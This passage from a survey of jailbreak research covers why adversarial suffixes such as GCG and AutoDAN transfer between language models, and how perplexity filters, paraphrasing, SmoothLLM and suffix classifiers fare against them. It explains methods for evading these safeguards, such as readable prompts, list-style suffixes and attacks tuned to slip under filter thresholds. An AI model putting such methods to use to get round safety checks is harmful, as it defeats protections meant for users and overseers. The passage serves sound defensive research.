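|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Attention Sharpening did about as well as Token Highlighter without extra computation. With Attention Sharpening, 28% of the attacks still worked on Gemma 2 and 75% still worked on Mistral. SmoothLLM blocked the most attacks but made ordinary answers much worse.

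The result only weakly supports the attention account. Sharpening can concentrate attention on the request, which makes a refusal more likely. It can also concentrate attention on the attacker's text, and the model may then lose track of the request and fail to give a useful harmful answer. Both outcomes count as a successful defence, but only the first restores the attention that the attack took away.

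Yin and colleagues built a detector that uses the signs of harm that survive an attack. It reads the model's activations in a single pass and flags a prompt if enough of them look harmful. The detector needs no training, but only someone running the model can use it because it needs access to the activations.

They tested the detector on ten collections of harmful and harmless prompts, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. With Llama-3-8B, the detector averaged 0.888, slightly better than the 0.880 of WildGuard, a model trained specifically for this task. With Llama-2-7B, it averaged only 0.752. On one collection of jailbreaks, it scored 0.976 with the small model Gemma-2B, while counting the model's own refusals as detections scored 0.270. A model can therefore contain a clear internal signal that a prompt is harmful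 even when it answers the prompt.

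## Why two models share the same weakness

GCG chooses a suffix's tokens to weaken refusal in the source model, yet the same suffix sometimes works on a target model with different weights and often a different tokenizer and training data. Researchers have suggested that the two models learned the same patterns from similar data, that one was trained on the other's answers, or that both descend from the same pretrained model. Each explanation has some evidence, but none accounts for all the results.

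### Features that many models learn

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential explanation of adversarial images. They define a feature as any pattern in the input that helps a classifier predict the right label. The shape of a cat's ears is a robust feature, because an attacker can't alter it without visibly changing the picture. A faint texture might also predict "cat", but an attacker could reverse it by changing each pixel slightly, which makes it a non-robust feature. Training for accuracy rewards a classifier for using both. An adversarial image changes the non-robust features, so it can fool any classifier that relies on the same ones.

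Zou and colleagues suggested that models with different architectures are likely to learn the same useful patterns, which could explain transfer and perhaps universality. The closest example in language is the trigger "nobody", found by Wallace and colleagues, which exploited a training-data bias that several models had learned. Jailbreaks fit this explanation less well, because a request has no correct label and no one has identified the patterns that a typical GCG suffix exploits.

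*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* describes other theories of transfer between classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues traced it to properties of the data, while Demontis and colleagues argued that the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients also matter.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, applied the idea of features to jailbreak suffixes. They took 1,000 harmless requests and had a language model write the answers either as poems or as structured lists of points. They then optimised a suffix that would make a model answer in that style. Some suffixes were text, and others were embeddings. The researchers tried each suffix on 500 harmless requests, to see whether it produced the style, and on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers:

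| Model | Style | Text suffix: right style | Text suffix: ASR | Embedding suffix: right style | Embedding suffix: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Poem | 88.4% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | List of points | 87.0% | 67.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Poem | 77.0% | 66.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Mistral-7B | List of points | 88.4% | 88.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

On Llama-2, a suffix trained only to make the model write harmless lists also worked as a jailbreak, while one trained for poems had almost no effect. Similarly, on Llama 3, embedding suffixes trained for lists jailbroke the model 93.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% for poems. The Mistral results are harder to interpret because that model has weak safety training and may answer many harmful requests without a suffix.

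One possible reason for the difference is that a list usually opens with "1.", so the response can't begin with the usual first words of a refusal, whereas a model can refuse in verse. If so, the list suffix is another way to control the first token.

Models from both Meta and OpenAI share the weakness to lists. The researchers also fine-tuned two Llama models and three GPT models on the harmless answers, without any suffix. In all five, lists damaged safety much more than poems did. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from zero to 72.7% with lists, 4.9% with poems and 0.5% with ordinary harmless answers.

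The team also ran the reverse test, optimising suffixes on harmful requests and then adding them to harmless ones. One text suffix that jailbroke Llama-2 77.8% of the time also made it answer harmless requests in bullet points 78.6% of the time. Two embedding suffixes often made the model write in the style of a BASIC program or repeat itself. Other suffixes produced no style the researchers could recognise.

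These experiments show that a jailbreak suffix can carry a meaningful instruction, and that different models can be vulnerable to the same instruction. They are weaker evidence about transfer, because the researchers optimised suffixes separately for each model. The styles are easy for people to recognise, unlike the faint patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' theory. Zhao, Li and colleagues accept that suffixes may also use features that people can't recognise.

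### Learning from another model's answers

Zou and colleagues had a more specific explanation for their high success rate on GPT-3.5. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers, so it is roughly a distilled version of ChatGPT, meaning a model trained to imitate it. Research on image models had found that attacks transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this explanation by distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and checking whether attacks on those models improved.

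The paper that proposed the conjecture contains a partial test of it. Among the source models compared, LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers produced the suffixes with the highest average success on a group of black-box models. But the conjecture predicts that these suffixes should work especially well against Claude, and an average over several models can't show that. The later comparisons on GPT-3.5 count against the conjecture, because suffixes from Vicuna did no better than suffixes from Llama-2.

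Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) came closer to the proposed test in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They first looked for a general relationship between how similar two models are and how well jailbreaks transfer between them, then used distillation to make models more similar.

#### Measuring similarity

Activations from two models can't be compared directly, because the models may have different numbers of activations and use them in different ways. Angell and colleagues therefore compared which prompts each model treats as similar, using a measure from earlier work by Huh and colleagues:

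1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, record the activations at the last token, four fifths of the way through the layers.
2. For each prompt, find the 100 other prompts whose activations are closest to it in that model. Each link from a prompt to a neighbour goes into a set, $G_A$ for one model and $G_B$ for the other.
3. Divide the number of links that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one:

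$$\text{similarity}=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

If the two models share 60 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, their lists contain 140 different neighbours per prompt, and the similarity is 60/140 = 0.43. Rotating or doubling all of a model's activations wouldn't change the result, because the same prompts would still be closest together. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure largely separate from refusal.

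#### Which jailbreaks transfer

The team tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. The team measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by its average score, and counted it as successful on the target model if the target's best answer scored at least 0.5.

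Ten answers were needed because a single answer is unreliable. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1.

For each of the 380 source-target pairs, the researchers calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

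Strength was never a poor predictor of success when the two models were very similar. For less similar pairs, its accuracy as a predictor varied, but was still high for some. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

AUROC measures how well a predictor ranks jailbreaks that transfer above those that don't, so it could be high even if only 1% of the prompts worked on the target. Models from the same family also tend to share training data and safety methods, which may produce both similar activations and transfer without one causing the other.

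Most of the prompts came from neither GCG nor AutoDAN. Two strategies reused published GCG suffixes, but many others used role-play, encodings, rules about the answer's style, or rewording by a language model. The results are therefore better evidence about jailbreaks in general than about either attack.

#### Making two models more similar

The distillation experiment used three pairs of models from different families. Each student learned from its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. The researchers mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training, but never showed it how the teacher responded to harmful requests.

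Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models agreed on an average of about 59 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, up from 44. The other two pairs gained between 0.10 and 0.12. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because those models were already about as similar as they could become.

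After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student also worked better on the teacher. This held for the fixed collection of prompts and for new GCG suffixes optimised on the student, using a harmful answer as the target instead of the usual affirmative opening. The suffixes from the distilled student transferred better in all three pairs, at every level of strength the team checked.

This is the best evidence that learning from a model's answers can create a shared weakness, because the researchers changed the student rather than just observing a correlation. It also makes Zou and colleagues' conjecture more plausible, although it doesn't show that the effect was important for Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

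Some doubt remains because fine-tuning changes which prompts count as strong on the student, so the comparison before and after distillation uses different sets of prompts. A control student trained on an unrelated model's answers would have shown whether the improvement depends on having the right teacher.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because models that represent harmless text in similar ways might also have similar gaps in their safety training.

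### Why text transfers and activations don't

Similar models don't share every weakness. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that whether an attack transfers depends on whether it changes a model's input or its internal activations. They wanted to explain why two earlier studies had found that image jailbreaks hardly transfer between vision-language models, which accept both images and text, even though text jailbreaks transfer between language models and adversarial images transfer between image classifiers.

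#### Two networks with the same outputs

Their argument starts with a simple network that converts an input $x$ into $H$ activations, $\phi(x)$, and then combines these into a single output using the weights $w$:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$$

A second network has the same activations after a rotation (or a reflection) $Q$, and its weights compensate for the change:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

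The changes cancel out, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Any text attack that works on one therefore works on the other.

An attack on the activations adds a list of numbers $\delta$ to them directly. It changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, which are usually different. For example, suppose each network has two activations, and the first network outputs its first activation while the second network keeps the same information in its second activation and outputs that. Adding 1 to the first activation in both networks raises the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second's.

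The strongest activation attack of a given size points in the same direction as $w$. Its effect on the second network, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated version. If the rotation is random, $R$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. The average of $R$ is zero, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

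$$\mathbb{E}\,|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With $H=4{,}096$, which is common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this comes to about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues proved that the chance of $|R|$ being at least $t$ is no more than $2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$. The chance that an attack keeps even 10% of its strength is therefore less than 3 in a billion.

This also fits Angell and colleagues' results. Their similarity measure ignores rotations, so it would give these two networks a perfect score of 1, and text attacks do transfer perfectly between them.

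#### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on language models with soft prompts, which are lists of embeddings that an attacker optimises directly. They used eight models in three groups. The models in each group had the same number of activations, so that a soft prompt from one would fit the others. Each soft prompt had 80 embeddings, and they ran the attack five times per model. The results on the source models varied a lot from run to run, and even the successful soft prompts mostly failed to make other models' answers more harmful.

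Text attacks did much better on vision-language models. The team used GCG to optimise a suffix on two models at a time, with 25 AdvBench requests and no images, then tested it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single suffix. There was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image component made little or no difference.

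The range of transfer success rates matters as much as the maximum because it shows that being text allows an attack to transfer but doesn't guarantee it. The theory is therefore better at explaining why activation attacks fail than at explaining which suffixes succeed.

Activation attacks can also transfer if the models' activations point in similar directions. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts consistently transferred between these models. The average cosine similarity between two related models' activations for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

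The same reasoning may explain why the image jailbreaks did not transfer. These vision-language models use an adapter to convert an image into something the language model can process, and different models' adapters produce very different activations. An adversarial image therefore behaves more like an activation attack than a text attack. Attacks that optimised the adapter's output directly, instead of the image, did transfer.

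### How similar real models are

Real models don't compute identical functions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between them may go beyond a rotation. Recent work suggests a rotation is still a reasonable approximation for some purposes.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated the direction in a model's activations that does most to make it produce a given word, for thousands of words in language models from five families. They used 6,000 words to find the rotation that best matched one model's directions to another's, then tested it on 300 other words. The rotated directions were 92% as effective at steering the second model as directions converted by the best linear map, which can stretch and skew as well as rotate.

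This suggests that different models organise words in much the same way but along different axes, as in Gupta and colleagues' example. But Murphy and Brostow studied ordinary words in models without chat training, so the result may not apply to refusals. *SharedSAE* (2026), which looked for internal features common to several language models, also cautions that two models may use the same feature differently when predicting the next word, even if it is active in similar contexts.

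*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether similar training produces the same weaknesses. The researchers started with 75 small pretrained models, three for each of 25 datasets. Models trained on the same dataset differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each.

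The team gave every model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, sampled 20 answers to each, and measured how often the model failed to refuse. They then compared pairs of models:

| What the two models share | Correlation between their failure rates | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Same best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
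| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

A jailbreak counts as reliable if it works at least nine times out of ten. The last column shows how often the most effective of 91 handwritten templates was the same for both models.

In the bottom row, the models shared neither a pretraining run nor training data, yet the prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on another. Some of this agreement is expected, because all the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest templates. They also had the same architecture and safety training.

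Training two models on the same data makes their weaknesses only slightly more similar, which is a problem for the simplest version of the shared-features theory. If models learned their weaknesses mainly from the details of their data, two models trained on the same data should fail on nearly the same prompts. Much of the difference between models' weaknesses seems to come from chance during pretraining. Even repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because small hardware-related differences build up during training. The comparison may understate the importance of data, though, since the datasets could overlap.

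The models were small, and the prompts came from existing benchmarks rather than GCG or AutoDAN searches. A GCG suffix might transfer less well than a handwritten template, because the search can exploit details specific to one run.

### Models fine-tuned from a common source

If weaknesses depend on the pretraining run, a suffix should transfer best to models from the same run. Developers often build on open models, so an attacker may have the weights of a product's source model without access to the product itself.

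Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, used GCG to optimise prompts on several publicly released, safety-trained models, then tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts optimised on a fine-tuned model's own source transferred significantly better than prompts from unrelated models. A linear classifier could use the source model's activations to separate the prompts that transferred from those that worked only on the source.

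This agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that models from the same run have nearly the same weaknesses, and with the transfer of soft prompts between Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuned models. It may also help explain why Meade and colleagues saw no transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat, which come from separate pretraining runs. However, many of those suffixes had also failed on their own source model.

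Fine-tuning can remove the shared weakness, though, if it is designed to. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. In three model families, suffixes optimised on the original models never worked on the protected versions, and suffixes optimised on the protected versions almost never worked on the originals. A product built on an open model therefore probably inherits many of that model's weaknesses unless it is fine-tuned to remove them.

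### Whether readable text transfers better

Liu and colleagues suggested that AutoDAN transfers better than GCG because readable text is less likely to overfit to the source model. One argument for this is that a search limited to readable text covers far fewer strings, so it is less likely to find one that works only because of a quirk in that model.

GCG seems to overfit late in a search. AutoDAN's prefixes are more readable than GCG's suffixes, but they are also longer and start from human writing, so comparing the two methods can't show that readability prevents overfitting.

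Results on newer models make the comparison harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues' best AutoDAN prompt worked on more than half of requests to GPT-4o, even though they made it on Llama-3, where AutoDAN almost always failed. Neither overfitting to Llama-3 nor a weakness carrying over from Llama-3 to GPT-4o explains this result.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of an AutoDAN prompt made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that also produced an unsafe answer from OPT-125m. This is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because OPT-125m is a small model without safety training.

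Readability is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. The best GCG suffixes transferred very well to Vicuna and some vision-language models, while the handwritten DAN prompt is readable but almost never worked on GPT-3.5.

Transfer may depend on whether the text is meaningful to models, which isn't the same as whether it is meaningful to people. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their suffixes contained a nearly readable instruction to repeat the first sentence with "Sure", which is close to the search's objective. They also had the impression that suffixes optimised on more requests and more models tended to have more recognisable structure. If so, readability could be partly a result of searching for text that works widely, rather than the reason the text works widely. Zhao, Li and colleagues' bullet-point suffix likewise acted as an instruction about style, although the search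 was only for suffixes that produced harmful answers.

The readable AutoDAN by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues could provide a fairer test, because changing its weight $w$ makes the suffix more or less readable while the rest of the search stays the same. If readability itself helps transfer, more readable suffixes should transfer better than less readable ones of the same length that work equally well on the source model.

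## Readability and detection

Readable text is harder to filter out, whether or not it transfers better. A simple program can catch most GCG suffixes because they look unlike ordinary writing, but it usually misses AutoDAN's prefixes. Other safeguards check what a prompt asks for or what the model answers, so readable wording helps an attacker less against them.

### Measuring how unusual a text is

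Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of $t$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $x_i$. Suppose a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the probabilities were 0.002, 0.001 and 0.0005, the perplexity would be 1,000.

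Liu and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of the jailbreaks they made for each model:

| Text | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN prompt | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| AutoDAN-GA | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 46 | 39 | 54 |
| GCG | 1,532 | 459 | 1,028 |

On Vicuna, the average perplexity of GCG's prompts is 33 times that of AutoDAN-HGA's. AutoDAN's search makes the handwritten prompt somewhat less natural. On Vicuna and Llama-2, the word-level search makes it less natural still, probably because it swaps in synonyms without checking that they fit the sentence. Some of AutoDAN's advantage over GCG may come from its longer prompts, since a model predicts words better when it has more preceding text.

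GCG suffixes sometimes contain readable fragments. Zou and colleagues noticed one that was nearly a readable instruction to repeat a sentence with "Sure". But a few natural words do little to lower a suffix's perplexity when the tokens around them are very unlikely.

Perplexity also doesn't measure meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good" and 237 for "This film is bad", although the sentences mean opposite things. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the score to 1,045, about the same as an average GCG jailbreak for Llama-2. A filter that rejects unlikely text will therefore also reject some harmless prompts that contain typos.

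### Choosing a threshold

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt that scores above a threshold. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench. All of these harmful requests therefore pass the filter when they have no suffix, and the model itself has to refuse them. They optimised GCG suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco and tested the filter with five models. The filter caught every attack on four of the models and 99% of attacks on the other, ChatGLM-6B.

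Averaging perplexity over the whole prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. If 80 tokens of ordinary prose have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 60. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which checks the prompt ten tokens at a time and rejects it if any stretch has too high a perplexity. It caught every attack on all five models.

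Both filters also raised many false alarms. On harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat models, the basic filter rejected an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rates depended on which model computed the perplexity, and with the windowed filter they ranged from 2.5% for ChatGLM to 16.2% for Guanaco.

Even rejecting 6.3% of harmless prompts is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that catches every attack will also reject about 63 harmless prompts per attack. Jain and colleagues considered this unacceptable for a filter used alone, and suggested checking suspicious prompts further instead of rejecting them.

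Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked more closely at the false alarms by comparing 1,407 GCG prompts they generated on Vicuna with about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. The only ones below 200 still had the original row of exclamation marks as their suffix, so they didn't count these as real attacks.

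Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. These prompts tended to be very short, or to contain code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. GCG prompts are longer, because each consists of a complete request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens.

They measured performance with the F2 score, which penalises a missed attack more heavily than a false alarm. If $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms, the score is

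$$F_2=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP}$$

The best simple threshold, about 1,000, had an F2 score of 87.2%, compared with 94.2% for the two-number classifier. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set, and its F2 score implies at most about two false alarms among some 26,000 ordinary prompts.

That result is probably optimistic. All the GCG attacks came from one program with its default settings and used only 67 different requests, so the classifier may partly have learned their typical length. It also missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set. Their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

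AutoDAN gets past perplexity filters for the same reason. Liu and colleagues tested both attacks against a filter with its threshold based on AdvBench, as in the work by Jain and colleagues. These are the success rates by phrase list:

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | With filter | Guanaco-7B | With filter | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97.1% | 39.2% | 98.1% | 40.6% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
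| AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

The filter stopped none of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It also let through many of the GCG attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco, whereas Jain and colleagues' filter had caught every GCG attack on those models. This may be because GCG stopped as soon as the reply contained no refusal phrase. On an easily jailbroken model, that can happen while most of the suffix is still exclamation marks, which have very low perplexity. The filter caught all the GCG attacks on Llama-2, where the search usually has to run longer.

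An attacker who knows about the filter can also make GCG search for more natural text. Jain and colleagues tried this and found that making the text natural conflicted with making the attack succeed. Depending on suffix length, 17% to 32% of the attacks passed the windowed filter, and their average success rate was 32% to 52%. The researchers concluded that the text-search methods of the time were too weak to achieve both goals. Within months, the readable gradient attack by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues did much better.

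### Later versions of the perplexity test

Plain GCG output is still easy to recognise. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tested this with fingerprints, which are secret prompts that a model's owner can use to identify copies of the model. One fingerprinting method creates its prompts with a version of GCG. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters separated 128 of these fingerprints almost perfectly from real users' messages to chatbots. The fingerprints weren't jailbreaks, but the result suggests that GCG's gibberish is recognisable whatever its purpose.

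*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a way to find the adversarial tokens in a prompt. The method combines each token's probability with information about neighboring tokens, because a run of unlikely tokens is more suspicious than a single one, which might be a rare name. A system that knows where the suffix is could remove it and keep the rest of the prompt.

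Perplexity also depends on the model that calculates it, which makes it hard to compare attacks fairly. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) replaces the neural network with counts of how often short sequences of tokens occur in a very large collection of text. With pairs of tokens, for example, the probability of $b$ after $a$ is roughly

$$p(b\mid a)=\frac{\text{number of times } ab \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times } a \text{ occurs}}$$

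This applies the same test to every attack, whichever model it targets, and lets anyone look up which pairs made a prompt suspicious. The researchers set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, then adapted GCG, AutoDAN and other attacks to stay below it. The adapted attacks kept most of their success. GCG's perplexity is therefore high mostly because nothing in its loss discourages gibberish, not because the attack needs gibberish to work.

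### Rewording the prompt

Instead of looking for a jailbreak, a defence can change every prompt slightly in the hope of breaking any jailbreak it contains. Paraphrasing does this by having another language model reword the prompt before the chat model reads it. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the rewording and measured GCG's ASR on three models:

| Model | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | No attack |
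|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It couldn't help much on Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request even without an attack. Attack success on Alpaca fell slightly, partly because GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to reword a harmful request and passed on its refusal instead.

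Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Vicuna with 100 AdvBench requests. Without paraphrasing, both attacks succeeded 97% of the time. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the prompts first, GCG's rate fell to 6% and AutoDAN's to 68%. GPT-3.5 usually left out the GCG suffix because it made no sense, but kept the meaning of AutoDAN's prefix.

Paraphrasing is also very similar to the rewording in AutoDAN's own search, so a prefix that came through that search has a good chance of still working after it is paraphrased. But AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna still fell by nearly 30 percentage points, so some of its success there depends on the exact wording that the search found.

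The paraphrasing defence makes ordinary answers worse, because rewording can lose details of what the user wanted. On AlpacaEval, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Occasionally, GPT-3.5 answered the user's question instead of rewording it, and Vicuna thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker with the paraphrasing model's weights could get an adversarial string through it intact. This attack would be harder if a company kept its paraphrasing model secret.

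A gentler defense leaves the text unchanged but splits it into different tokens. The word "studying", for example, might become "study" and "ing". This can disrupt GCG because it optimizes its suffix for one particular sequence of tokens. When Jain and colleagues randomly split tokens this way, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, a much smaller reduction than with paraphrasing. The splitting also raised the share of harmful requests Vicuna complied with when there was no attack from 6% to 11%, perhaps because its safety training had covered only normally split text.

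### Random changes to characters

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that GCG suffixes stop working after small changes. Without a defence, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama-2. Randomly replacing 10% of the characters in each suffix reduced both rates below 1%.

A defender doesn't know whether a prompt contains an adversarial suffix, or where, so SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt. It makes several copies, each with different random changes, and collects the model's reply to each. A judge then decides which replies are harmful. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful replies. Otherwise, it returns one of the harmless ones.

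In the Llama-2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If this breaks the attack in 80% of copies, the attack succeeds against a single altered copy 20% of the time. With a majority vote among ten copies, it succeeds only if at least six still work, which has a probability of about 0.6%.

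Robey and colleagues proved a general version of this calculation, assuming that every suffix has a number $k$ such that the attack always fails if at least $k$ characters change and always works otherwise. Real suffixes don't have such a sharp limit, and some characters surely matter more than others, so the proof doesn't guarantee a particular success rate in practice.

Two copies were enough to make a large difference:

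| Change to 10% of the prompt | GCG on Vicuna | GCG on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 52.0% |
| Replace scattered characters | 13.9% | 3.1% |
| Insert extra characters | 19.1% | 2.8% |
| Replace one continuous block | 39.8% | 11.0% |

Replacing a block of characters was least effective, probably because the block can fall within the request and leave the suffix untouched. With more than six copies, replacing scattered characters cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models. A version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better than the original.

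Readable jailbreaks were harder to block. The main experiments didn't include AutoDAN, but they did test PAIR, which also produces readable text. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Averaged over four models, SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

A GCG suffix works through the particular tokens that the search selected, and one wrong letter can split a word into several unfamiliar tokens, so random character changes can disable it. Ordinary prose contains many clues to its meaning, so a model can usually still understand an instruction with a few typing errors, especially as its pretraining data contained plenty of misspelled text. Random changes therefore damage a readable jailbreak about as much as they damage an ordinary question. Changing enough characters to stop the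 jailbreak would also worsen the model's answers to ordinary questions.

SmoothLLM noticeably reduces accuracy even at low settings. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Hu and colleagues found that SmoothLLM made answers to ordinary prompts much worse. Robey and colleagues suggested a variant that uses the altered copies only to decide whether a prompt is safe, then answers the original prompt. This variant did as well as an undefended model on a test of following instructions, and its protection was similar to that of standard SmoothLLM.

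Running the model on every copy also takes a lot of computation, because a provider would have to do it for every prompt, including the harmless ones. Checking one prompt still takes far less computation than creating one attack, since SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 copies, while GCG tests about 256,000 candidates to make one suffix. But an attacker can use a good suffix many times.

### Detectors trained on suffixes

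Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, trained a classifier to recognise adversarial suffixes. Their system first splits a prompt into roughly sentence-length pieces, using a model that can find boundaries even without normal punctuation. BERT, a small language model, then labels each piece as normal or adversarial, and the system passes only the normal pieces to the chat model. A harmful request therefore arrives without its suffix, and the model can refuse it as usual.

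To train BERT, the researchers attached suffixes from a set of about 419,000 to harmless instructions. Some of the suffixes came from GCG and the rest from models that had learned to imitate its output. Because a model can learn to write working suffixes, the researchers had suspected that suffixes share a recognisable pattern. The filter reduced the success rate of the strongest suffix attacks to below 4%, even though an attack counted as successful if any one of several suffixes worked.

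If the system raises a false alarm, deleting the suspected suffix removes only part of the user's message, while rejecting the prompt loses all of it. But the system's training data contained gibberish only at the end of prompts, and Eddoubi and colleagues showed that GCG can also place its tokens before the request. AutoDAN's prefixes would probably be even harder to detect, since most of their sentences look normal when read separately.

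Khachaturov and Mullins also discuss erase-and-check, an earlier defence by Kumar and colleagues with a mathematical guarantee. It deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs a safety classifier on each shortened version. If a 20-token suffix follows a harmful request, one of those versions is exactly the original request. So if the classifier recognises the request by itself as harmful, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can hide it.

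The guarantee covers only attacks up to a fixed length, and each extra token requires another check, so a 20-token suffix requires 21 checks. An AutoDAN prefix is as long as a handwritten jailbreak, which can run to hundreds of tokens, so checking every possible deletion would take far more computation.

### Why readable jailbreaks can still be caught

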